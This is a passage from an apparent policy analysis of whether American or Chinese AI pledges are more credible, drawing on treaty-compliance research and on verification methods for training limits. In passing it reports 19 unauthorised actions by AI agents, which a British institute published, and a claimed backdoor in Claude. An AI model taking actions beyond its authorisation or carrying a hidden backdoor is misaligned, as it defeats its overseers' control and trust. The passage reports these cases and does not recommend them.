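Two bills would extend the government's powers, but only over access to technology and the release of models. The Remote Access Security Act would bring foreigners' remote use of controlled technology under export law. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing programme before releasing them. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if both chambers have not passed it when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

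A law to enforce a training ceiling would have to go further and define the ceiling, make developers register large runs in advance, let inspectors into data centres and give a regulator the power to stop a run. Under the *Medellín* ruling, ratifying a treaty might not be enough without such a law.

### Courts, elections and lobbying

A developer that objected to a limit could ask a court to suspend it, and the California judge took less than a month to block the measures against Anthropic. A training ceiling based on a strained reading of export law would be vulnerable, especially since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. But the 2018 export law exempts most decisions from the usual form of judicial review, and the appeals court in Washington was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon on national security. A rival could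 not predict the outcome of such a case with much confidence.

An election can quickly undo limits on AI firms. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting requirement, on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2025 his Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind Biden's AI export rule, which covered model weights. A statute would be more durable, but a president who disliked it could enforce it weakly.

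Companies also try to shape the rules and who makes them. Leading the Future, a political fund that supporters of the AI industry launched in 2025 with more than $100 million, backs candidates who favour light regulation. Companies can also lobby against a competitor or a business partner. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about Anthropic's safeguards with the White House before the June order. Kessler would not confirm this, and said the order was based on the government's own evaluation.

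Most of these reversals happen in public. A rival government can read an injunction or a revoked executive order the same day, just as it would learn of an open withdrawal from a treaty. Such reversals make an American pledge less likely to last, but they add little to the discount because the rival knows about them.

### American and Chinese command compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
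| Speed | Anthropic shut down two models within hours | Meta and Manus took about four months to undo their deal |
| Breadth | Strong over exports and contracts, weak over training | Almost anything officials know about |
| Durability | The June order lasted 18 days, and a court blocked other measures within a month | Firms went without the chips for months, until officials relented |
| Visibility | The June order became public the same night; the research pause took about two months | Chip orders emerged through anonymous sources |

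Comparing speed makes the United States look better than it should, because switching off a model is much easier than separating two merged companies. The breadth of each government's power is a more important difference. Chinese officials can tell a developer to stop a training run without first finding a statute that applies, although they do need to know about the run.

American enforcement was easier to watch. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter by the next day. Reporters soon had the text, and users could check that the models were gone. A Chinese diplomat in Washington could have followed the order, the company's compliance, the objections in Congress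 and the withdrawal without secret intelligence.

But the government had not published the letter. The order became public because Anthropic announced it, and customers would have noticed anyway. Neither would apply to a restriction on research into unreleased models. VandeHei reported that the cryptography talks had been under way since the summer and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A rival might take months longer to learn that Washington had restricted a training run than to learn that it had restricted a product.

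The first worked example put b, the probability of an unauthorised violation, at 20 per cent for the open state. The events of 2026 justify a lower estimate, at least for promises about who can use a model. If b is 10 per cent, the open state's discount falls from 28 to 19 per cent at signing and from 10.9 to 7.3 per cent after one silent year, compared with 14.5 and 11.4 per cent for the controlled state. There is less reason to lower b for a ceiling on training, where American powers are weakest.

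The government could gain more control over research by requiring security clearances, as the NSA is considering for cryptography. But engineers with clearances have weaker whistleblower protection and risk prosecution if they talk to a reporter. If clearances cut the chance of detecting an ordered violation from 60 to 20 per cent, the open state's discount after a silent year would be 11.1 per cent even with b at 10 per cent, almost the same as the controlled state's.

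## Regime type and the record of keeping agreements

In the first worked example, the open and the controlled state each had a 10 per cent chance of ordering a violation. Many people would give the open state a lower figure because they believe democracies keep their promises better. AI pledges are too few and too new to test that belief, but political scientists have tested it on older promises, especially military alliances and an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule on foreign payments.

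### Broken alliances

Wars show whether allies keep their promises. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states honoured about 75 per cent of their alliance commitments from 1816 to 1944. Non-democracies were more likely than democracies to break theirs. Leeds reasoned that forming an alliance requires sacrifices, so governments seldom sign one they expect to abandon. Leeds therefore expected most violators to be states that suffer little for breaking their word or that have changed since they signed. The data supported both ideas. Violations were more common after a shift in a state's power or in the way it made policy, and major powers were more likely to break commitments than other states. The finding about major powers is equally a reason to doubt pledges by the United States and by China.

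The share of promises kept depends heavily on what researchers count as breaking one, and also on the period they study. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) pointed out that many treaties apply only in specified circumstances, so an ally that stays out of a war may not have broken its promise. *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the record to 2003, and *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) reassessed two centuries of alliances with updated data and different coding rules.

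| Study | What the researchers counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Counts before 2000 | Whether an ally joined the war | About 25% |
| Leeds | Whether an ally met its specific obligations, 1816–1944 | About 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | Obligations in wars of 1945–2003 | 22% |
| Chiba and colleagues | Alliances that a war activated, over two centuries | About two-thirds |

Leeds's comparison of regimes stops in 1944, and the low figure for the years after 1945 makes it harder to apply that comparison to present governments.

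Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, reached the opposite conclusion about democracies. Other scholars had treated the longer duration of democracies' alliances as evidence that democracies are reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch replied that a formal treaty is most useful to a state whose help others would otherwise doubt, so durable treaties may be a sign of weakness. They also argued that most voters have little reason to follow foreign policy in quiet times, so a small interested group can obtain an alliance that the wider public later refuses to fight for. In their data, democracies came to an ally's aid less often than other states. The main objection is again about measurement, since failing to intervene does not always breach an alliance's terms.

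Their argument fits AI quite well. Few voters would notice a limit on training runs when the government accepted it, but many might object later if the limit seemed to be letting China take the lead.

A third view is that regime type hardly matters. *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* (Nieman and Gibler, 2023) argues that democracies look reliable because they cluster in peaceful regions, especially Western Europe, where nobody tests their commitments. After accounting for how dangerous a state's surroundings were, Nieman and Gibler found democracies no more reliable than other regimes. One of their examples is France, which abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938 although both were democracies. If they are right, we can infer little from the good record of democracies about a pledge between the United States and China, which would come under strain from the start.

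### A promise about foreign payments

Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current dealings with foreigners. If an importer owes money abroad, the authorities must make the foreign currency available. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF publishes data on who complies.

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Among countries that had accepted the rule, democracy made almost no difference to compliance once Simmons controlled for economic conditions and other factors. Simmons's earlier research on countries that had joined by 1980 had found democracies less compliant. The 38 members with perfect records included the United States, Canada and Sweden, but also Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France and Italy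 imposed restrictions at some point.

The rule of law mattered far more than elections. Simmons measured it on a six-point scale from a firm that rates countries for investors. Countries score high if they have strong courts, sound institutions and orderly successions. A rise from 2.3 to 5.7 cut the probability of a violation by 45 percentage points. A weakness of this measure is that a firm advising investors may mark a country down for the payment restrictions themselves. Still, the finding suggests that a rival should care more about whether a government obeys its own laws than about whether it faces elections.

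States with more competent bureaucracies were more likely to commit violations. An increase in bureaucratic quality of similar statistical size raised the probability of a violation by 38 percentage points, since a state needs capable officials to control foreign payments. Command over AI firms can likewise be used to keep a pledge or to break it, as Biopreparat showed for command over scientists.

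Simmons also estimated the effect of the promise itself. A country that had recently lifted its restrictions had a 69 per cent chance of imposing them if it had accepted the rule, and an 87 per cent chance if it had not. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last imposed restrictions, and almost vanished by the sixth year.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that countries choose whether to accept the rule, and those that accept it might have behaved well without it. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. Some causes of both signing and compliance, such as a government's real commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for such hidden causes and concluded that they explained between 31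 and 95 per cent of the effect that the standard method attributes to the promise. The remaining effect was a 13 per cent reduction in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select well-behaved members and restrain them. They also criticised von Stein's model for its strong statistical assumptions and argued that selection explained little of the gap between the two results. The dispute matters less to a rival than to scholars. If only governments that intend to comply will sign, a signature is a reason to lower the estimate of *a*, even if the treaty restrains nobody.

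But a signature can reveal intentions only if signing is hard for a government that plans to cheat. The IMF generally urged countries to remove their restrictions before accepting Article VIII, whereas the United States and China did not have to change anything to make their 2026 promises. They could make a future pledge more informative by agreeing that it takes effect only after each side has passed a law requiring developers to register large training runs. Even then, von Stein's results suggest that the pledge would do little to keep a government compliant once its reasons for signing had gone.

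### Why easy promises have good records

Many international lawyers are impressed by how often states comply with treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most breaches come from vague wording, limited capacity or slow change at home, and that help and discussion work better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom responded in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that the record looks good partly because governments avoid promising anything difficult. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a shallow agreement without changing their behavior.

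Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a government that gives up more has more to gain by cheating. The deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of detection that deters cheating, is G/(G + L), where G is what a government gains by cheating and L is what it loses if caught. If a ceiling on training is so high that secretly exceeding it gains a government only a tenth of what it would lose if caught, the threshold is about 9 per cent. If a lower ceiling makes the gain equal to the loss, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Monitoring that easily deters violations of the higher ceiling could therefore be too weak to deter violations of the lower one.

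The main objection is that depth is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the agreement. Chayes and Chayes also have a point about AI, where vague terms and disobedient firms could produce many breaches that no government wants. But a few years of good behaviour on an incident hotline shouldn't reassure a rival much, because it would be weak evidence of how either government would treat a limit that kept its best companies from building their next model.

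### Audience costs

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gave the best-known reason for believing democracies. He modelled a crisis in which each side can attack, back down or keep escalating in public. A leader who escalates and then backs down faces a penalty at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the crisis goes on. A leader who faces a high penalty is less likely to back down, so the other side has more reason to believe the threat. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs because voters can remove them.

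The same reasoning applies to promises. If voters punish a leader for breaking a public pledge, the loss from being caught (L) is larger, so a lower chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain and loss are otherwise equal, an audience cost worth half the gain lowers the required chance of detection from 50 to 40 per cent.

Some autocrats face audience costs as well. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that leaders face these costs for backing down if domestic groups disapprove of the retreat and can coordinate to punish them, and if foreigners can see that punishment is possible. Party elites or senior officers can sometimes punish a leader as voters do in democracies. Weeks tested this on military disputes after the Second World War, measuring whether the target of a threat or show of force responded with force of its own. Democracies had no significant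 advantage over most kinds of autocracy, but personalist dictatorships, where one leader controls the careers and safety of everyone who might object, met force more often.

China's ruling party could in principle discipline its leader, so on Weeks's account the country's public commitments might be fairly credible. But Xi had the presidency's term limits removed in 2018 and has filled the top posts with allies, which makes punishment less likely. Party politics is also so secretive that a foreign government could hardly tell whether a threat of punishment existed.

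*The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser, 2012) challenged the evidence that democracies make more credible threats. It found that the standard datasets included many incidents in which nobody had made a coercive threat, so whether the other side responded was weak evidence about credibility. In a set of more than 200 explicit demands backed by threats of force between 1918 and 2001, democracies were no more successful than other states. However, a threat can fail even when it is believed, for example because the target decides to fight.

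All these studies concern threats, and voters may forgive a broken promise to a rival more readily than backing down from a threat, as many Germans forgave secret rearmament in the 1920s. If public approval halved the loss from being caught, the threshold in the example would rise from 50 to about 67 per cent. Audience costs may strengthen the argument from openness, but they cannot replace detection, because voters cannot punish a violation they never hear about.

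### Honest reporting

A pledge to report AI accidents depends on governments telling the truth about themselves, and here the evidence does favour democracies. *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, by Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, presents an index of how many of 240 economic statistics each government reported to international organisations, covering 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 (3,875 annual observations). The data come from the World Bank, which leaves out figures it does not consider credible, so a missing figure means that a government published nothing or published something too unreliable to use.

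Democracies reported more than autocracies on an index of whether governments publish economic figures. Hollyer and colleagues explained that bad economic news shows citizens of an autocracy that others are dissatisfied too, which makes protest easier to organise. Autocrats therefore have a reason to withhold such figures. Some publish them anyway, either to attract investment or because fear of an uprising makes the elite support the leader. The main objection to the index is that some governments are too poor to collect statistics. It also cannot detect convincing false figures, because it records only whether figures were published.

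*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared the economic growth that 184 countries reported between 1992 and 2013 with satellite measurements of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstated annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, which would turn true growth of 4 per cent into a reported 5.4 per cent. The exaggeration was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. Because light may track output differently in different economies, Martínez also allowed for economic structure, electrification and the quality of statistical agencies, and the pattern remained.

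An autocracy's report that it had no AI incidents therefore deserves some suspicion, particularly since satellites can't be used to count incidents. The studies provide much less evidence about whether a democracy's report would be complete. Democracies publish their unemployment rates but classify their weapons research, and they would probably also classify an accident in a military AI project.

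### Open withdrawal

Two of the best-known recent American reversals were made openly. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States and others lifted sanctions. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal. It reimposed sanctions in two stages, after 90 and 180 days. Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019.

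The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the agreement's notice rules delayed it until 4 November 2020. President Biden rejoined within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later.

The discount excludes withdrawals like these because they are public, so a rival needs a separate estimate of w, the chance that the other government will openly leave in any given year. If w is 10 per cent for the open state and 3 per cent for the controlled one (both numbers are invented), the chance of leaving within three years is 27 per cent for the open state and 9 per cent for the controlled one. In the first worked example, three silent years reduced the open state's discount to 1.4 per cent, so open withdrawal would by then be a much larger worry.

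Transparency cannot protect a rival against open withdrawal, because the rival already knows about it. Iran knew that Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal but could not make the United States lift the sanctions again. A government leaving an AI pledge can also choose when to leave. If the pledge limits training runs but not construction, the government can lawfully build data centres and stockpile chips, then withdraw when they are ready. Its rival may then start the race behind, even if newspapers had reported every purchase.

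Openness does provide some warning. In March 2015, before the parties concluded the Iran deal, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump then campaigned against both agreements. A Chinese official considering an American AI pledge can likewise follow the presidential campaign and knows that the next term begins in January 2029. In Beijing, a change of leader or policy may come with much less notice. A clause requiring a year's notice would help more than newspaper warnings because it would match the 12-month response time in Gan's example, but a determined government could still ignore it.

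Autocracies also leave agreements openly. North Korea announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2023. These well-known cases are not a fair sample for estimating w for either kind of regime. The particular worry about the United States is that increasing disagreement between its parties over foreign commitments makes its promises harder to keep. Bäcker-Peral and Park describe this growing worry in *Alliance Commitment in an Era of Partisan Polarization*.

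### Volatile politics and arms control

*Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) argued that political flux in a country makes arms control agreements with it more likely. The book catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only slightly more frequent than wars between states. They are rare partly because monitoring takes money and staff and can show an enemy where a country is weak.

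Vaynman measured a government's uncertainty about its adversary by how far its beliefs are from either extreme. A government that thinks its adversary is 90 per cent likely to have strong reasons to cheat will not sign an agreement. A new leader, a scandal or an election defeat may bring that estimate closer to 50 per cent. An agreement with intensive monitoring is then worth the risk, even though the two states are still adversaries. The same kind of upheaval has a milder effect between states that already trust each other, which hedge by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement and light reporting rules.

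The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles fits the first pattern. That September, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and so how much verification the treaty needed. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two leaders signed the treaty in December.

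The promises of 2026 fit this theory poorly. Washington and Beijing expect the worst of each other, so they should have signed either nothing or an agreement with strict monitoring. Instead they made three promises with no announced monitoring. A likely explanation, based on Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument, is that promises this shallow give neither side much reason to cheat. The Shenzhen understanding may not count as arms control in Vaynman's sense, because the book covers only written agreements between states.

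If Vaynman is right, American volatility could sometimes help, because an election that makes Beijing less sure of Washington's hostility could make a serious AI agreement possible. But the theory explains when states sign and how much monitoring they choose, not whether the agreement lasts. A later election could still end it, as happened with the Iran deal despite strict inspections.

### From alliances and currencies to AI

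These findings are hard to apply to AI mainly because the alliance and IMF studies measured breaches everyone could see. Other governments can see whether an ally sends its army, and importers notice at once when they cannot buy foreign currency. The results therefore concern a government's willingness to break its word in public and provide very little evidence about secret cheating. A list of treaty violators compiled in 1978 would probably have left out the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. If closed states hide their violations better, any comparison based on known violations will make them look more reliable than they are.

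The governments in these studies also had direct control over most of what they promised. A finance ministry can lift its own payment restrictions, but an AI pledge needs the cooperation of private developers, so the studies offer almost no guidance on unauthorised violations. Enforcement would differ too. Simmons thought that when a government broke Article VIII, investors punished it by taking their business elsewhere, but investors in AI might well reward a country whose companies exceeded a limit.

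The evidence supports at most a small adjustment for democracy when a rival estimates a. Leeds found democracies more reliable, Gartzke and Gleditsch found them less reliable, and Simmons found no difference. Cutting the open state's a from 10 to 8 per cent would lower its discount after one silent year only from 10.9 to 10.1 per cent. A rival would do better to ask whether the government that made the pledge is still in office, whether the pledge has become more burdensome to keep, and whether domestic law requires officials to honour it.

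## How rivals read each other, and what inspection changes

A Chinese official who reads the American press will find leaked secrets and sworn testimony, but also campaign speeches, lobbying and officials who contradict each other. Openness helps a rival only if the rival can pick out the information that matters and believes it. Inspectors could supply better evidence, especially about closed countries, where outsiders have few other sources.

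### When more information made things worse

Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord tested the common belief that openness helps prevent war. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, which summarised their 1999 article, they studied seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but war broke out in four. Openness often made the crisis worse, although its effect in 1914 was unclear. In one case, secrecy seems to have allowed tensions to ease.

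In 1967 Israel was an open society and Egypt was not. Israeli newspapers emphasised their leaders' most belligerent statements but also reported that the public was divided over how to respond. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt could find support in this coverage for whatever he already believed. He assumed he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, and war broke out in June.

Britain and France both had free presses in 1898, when they nearly fought over territory on the Upper Nile in the Fashoda crisis. Newspapers in each country played up threats, played down conciliatory remarks and printed views that no minister had authorised. The two governments kept talking in secret, and France eventually gave way. Finel and Lord thought the crisis might never have happened with less publicity.

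Lord's *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?* gives the example of Saddam Hussein. Before the 1991 Gulf War, he saw that Congress and the American public were lukewarm about driving his troops out of Kuwait and concluded that the United States was unwilling to fight a costly war.

Finel and Lord's sample of seven crises is small, and it is biased because it leaves out cases where openness reassured both sides early enough to prevent a crisis. Lord still considers openness good for international politics on balance. Lindley (2005), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, studied European diplomacy after Napoleon and four United Nations peacekeeping missions, and found that openness sometimes helped, sometimes failed and sometimes did harm. In January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia, and the British foreign secretary told the Tsar about it the next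 day. Russia then made Prussia back down, because the disclosure was a clear threat from a known source.

Katagiri and Min, in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, similarly argue that private messages between governments can be more precise than public statements, because policymakers struggle to find real signals in so much noise. Their argument favours the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. That same month, President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep that lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated such remarks as evidence of a "race mind-set" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A Chinese official could take either the agreement or the remark as the real American policy.

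In the crises that Finel and Lord studied, rivals largely had to judge intentions, such as whether Israel would fight. With an AI pledge, they may have to judge a fact, such as whether a company exceeded a limit, and the log of a training run is harder to misread than a speech. Noise should therefore distort a rival's estimate of a, the probability of an ordered violation, more than its ability to recognise a violation when the evidence appears. But a noisy press also produces more false reports. In the earlier false-alarm example, a report that an open state's firm had broken the pledge was correct 64 per cent of the time. If convincing false reports were three times as common, that figure would fall to 37 per cent.

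### The American case against Chinese pledges

Some American writers are sure that China would break an AI treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and its allies generally enforce treaties through domestic law, so their firms would more or less obey limits on AI. They expect that China would sign in order to cheat, and that the Communist Party would make sure Chinese firms ignored the rules. They add that China is behind in AI and would gain from slowing everyone else down, and they see no real chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a milder suspicion that Beijing will use talks mainly as cover for complaints about export controls.

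Dodge and Hochberg agree with defenders of authoritarian pledges that Beijing can control its firms, but they expect it to use that control to break the pledge. The Soviet Biopreparat programme shows that a state can do this. Their account of the United States is less convincing. Under the *Medellín* ruling, American courts might not enforce even a ratified treaty, and no statute limits training runs. They also write that American institutions prevented any cheating while past agreements were in force. That is hard to reconcile with the secret biodefence projects of the late 1990s, at least one of which a State Department official thought illegal.

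The point about slowing down has little to do with democracy. Any country that is behind may welcome a general limit, and Daley notes that the leading country has no incentive to accept monitoring if it expects a lasting advantage. The United States would have China's incentives if it fell behind.

Dodge and Hochberg compare China's likely behaviour to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. But Germany was a democracy until 1933, and its courts punished journalists who exposed the secret rearmament, so the example counts at least as much against trusting democracies.

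Later, the article makes a better point about Versailles, that other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. This fits the Allies' behaviour in 1926 and 1927, but it weakens the article's claim that verification is almost impossible against a hostile state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that British and French officials thought the intrusive Allied supervision of Germany had worked. As it wound down in the 1920s, British officials worried whether they could still check German compliance. They could not know everything the inspectors had missed. The pilots training at Lipetsk were beyond the inspectors' reach, much as a rented data centre abroad might be now.

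Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI itself is hard to inspect because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) This is a serious objection to rules about how people use a model, but a much weaker one to a limit on training, which takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Dodge and Hochberg say that neither computing power nor electricity is suited to inspections or ceilings, yet they want export controls that cover even chips already in circulation, which would also require someone to track the chips. They could reply that export controls still slow an adversary down when they are partly evaded, whereas a treaty that can be evaded restrains only the honest side.

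The Soviet record is also more mixed than they suggest. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors checked. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and American officials later said that Russia had begun developing a banned missile by the mid-2000s. This case suggests that the same country may behave differently when inspectors are present, though one case cannot prove that their departure made the difference.

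### How Chinese scholars see American promises

Dong (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the two sides more evenly in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong writes that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington, while Beijing cannot separate tests built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Dong also argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve to protect American firms and justify export controls, and that access to Anthropic's Mythos model followed political alliances more than safety records.

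The June order against Anthropic supports part of this complaint because it used export law to control a model. But it cut off British and Japanese customers as well as Chinese ones, so access did not simply depend on alliances.

Dong's article also shows that openness offers only limited reassurance. It begins with 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, which Dong could cite because Britain's AI Security Institute had published them. Publication gave Dong, a Chinese scholar, accurate information about failures in American technology but no persuasive reason to rely on American testing. The article calls for checks that are continuous, independent and jointly designed.

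Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, is more doubtful that checks can come first. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency build trust, whereas China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. Many in China also believe that American talk about security hides an intention to hold China back. Dong thinks waiting for trust is a mistake, because Cold War arms control went ahead without it. If Xiao is right about Chinese officials, Beijing may refuse inspectors until relations improve, even though inspectors might help to improve them.

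By September Xiao's main complaint was inconsistency. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing clear aims for the talks. By then suspicion had spread to ordinary software. China's national vulnerability database had reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba had banned its staff from using Claude.

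American policy has given Chinese readers other reasons for doubt. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how, within a year, Washington shifted from governing AI to deregulating it and renamed its AI Safety Institute.

None of the three Tsinghua articles mentions the American press, courts or whistleblowers as a reason to believe an American promise. Nor do they mention the American withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement. Their doubts are mostly about what the United States is trying to achieve, which affects *a*, and a free press does little to settle them. This evidence is thin because both writers work at the same university centre, and a scholar in Beijing may find it unwise to praise foreign newspapers.

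### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a country declares is what the country claims it is, and that the country is not doing more in secret. The paper covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months and describes six largely independent "layers" of checks.

| Layer | How it works | Does it depend on staff being free to speak? | Main weakness |
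|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they have run | No | Neither side may trust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and analysts check whether the declared work explains them | No | Technical problems remain unsolved |
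| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Yes | Those involved may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Yes | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Partly, since spies need human sources | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

None of the six layers needs a free press. A whistleblower can go straight to an inspector, for instance under a treaty clause of the kind Rotblat and Scher proposed. But the three layers that could work without cooperation from staff are the least ready. According to the paper, a determined government could probably get round the hardware until much more research has been done, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. For now, inspectors in a closed state would therefore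 depend heavily on people the state can intimidate.

Interviews can go badly, as they did in Iraq. In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors there, reported that the 11 people his team had asked to interview would speak only with an Iraqi official present. Iraq had none of the weapons that many foreign officials suspected it of hiding. Frightened employees behave in much the same way whether or not there is something to hide, so an inspector can learn very little from their silence.

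Dong's proposals include testing models before release and keeping records of their activity that would reveal any tampering. These would help with the first task, but they would not find an undeclared model. In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. The group acknowledges that some are much more mature than others. Still, scholars from both countries can at least agree on a list of methods to test.

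Data centres are also better suited to inspection than weapons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose verification devices in data centres and building one data centre, trusted by both sides, that could analyse the results without revealing private information. It says detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. So the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions would remain hard to verify even if both countries accepted inspectors elsewhere.

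### What inspectors could find in a closed state

Advanced chips come from only a few factories, and a government can't make them disappear by censoring the press or frightening employees. Inspectors could compare the number of chips that a country has bought or made with the number in its declared data centres. But if a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of them, the other 50,000 might be broken or resold, or they might be training a forbidden model. The count would be especially difficult in China, because smuggled chips appear in no official record and outsiders can only estimate how many chips Chinese factories produce.

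Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Daley points out that a large cluster of chips is fairly easy to identify because it needs power, cooling and networking. A treaty could also require its operator to keep tamper-evident logs, he says, but he lists several things this would miss. A government could build a hidden cluster, or a developer could split a training run among several firms or countries so that each part looked permissible. Better algorithms could produce a more dangerous model with the same computation, and a developer can improve a finished model by giving it more computing time to reason about each answer. These last two methods could defeat the purpose of a ceiling on training without breaking it.

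The first worked example gives some idea of how much inspection could help. Suppose inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each year of finding any ongoing violation, in addition to the rival's existing chance of learning about it. The middle column shows the result after one year without a detected violation. The last column assumes instead that inspectors visit only declared civilian sites, so they can catch firms but not governments. A government in either country would then cheat at a secret site, where the rival has a 20 per cent chance of finding out.

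| Discount after one silent year | No inspectors | Inspectors can find any violation | Inspectors visit only declared civilian sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 10.9% | 5.7% | 11.5% |
| Controlled state | 11.4% | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Full inspection roughly halves both discounts in the first year. After three silent years, it cuts the controlled state's discount from 7.1 to 0.9 per cent and the open state's from 1.4 to 0.2 per cent, so the controlled state gains far more. If inspectors see only declared civilian sites, the controlled state does better, because its firms are more obedient and the open state's press is little help against a secret programme.

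Inspection can also deter cheating. In an earlier example, some governments would cheat only if detection were unlikely, and both states had a discount of 24 per cent at signing. If inspectors raised the controlled state's chance of being caught from 20 to 60 per cent, its a would fall from 20 to 5 per cent and its discount to about 10 per cent. The open state's discount would stay at 24 per cent unless inspection also made its firms more obedient. An authoritarian government's control over its firms would therefore be worth most to a rival if that government gave up much of its secrecy.

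### Why governments refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman explain why such an offer is unlikely. In their model one country may secretly arm and another tries to stop it, either by monitoring an agreement or by a costly response such as an arms race or war. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. Leaving out a small adjustment for the delay before any punishment, cheating does not pay if

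[λ + d(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λΔ − k

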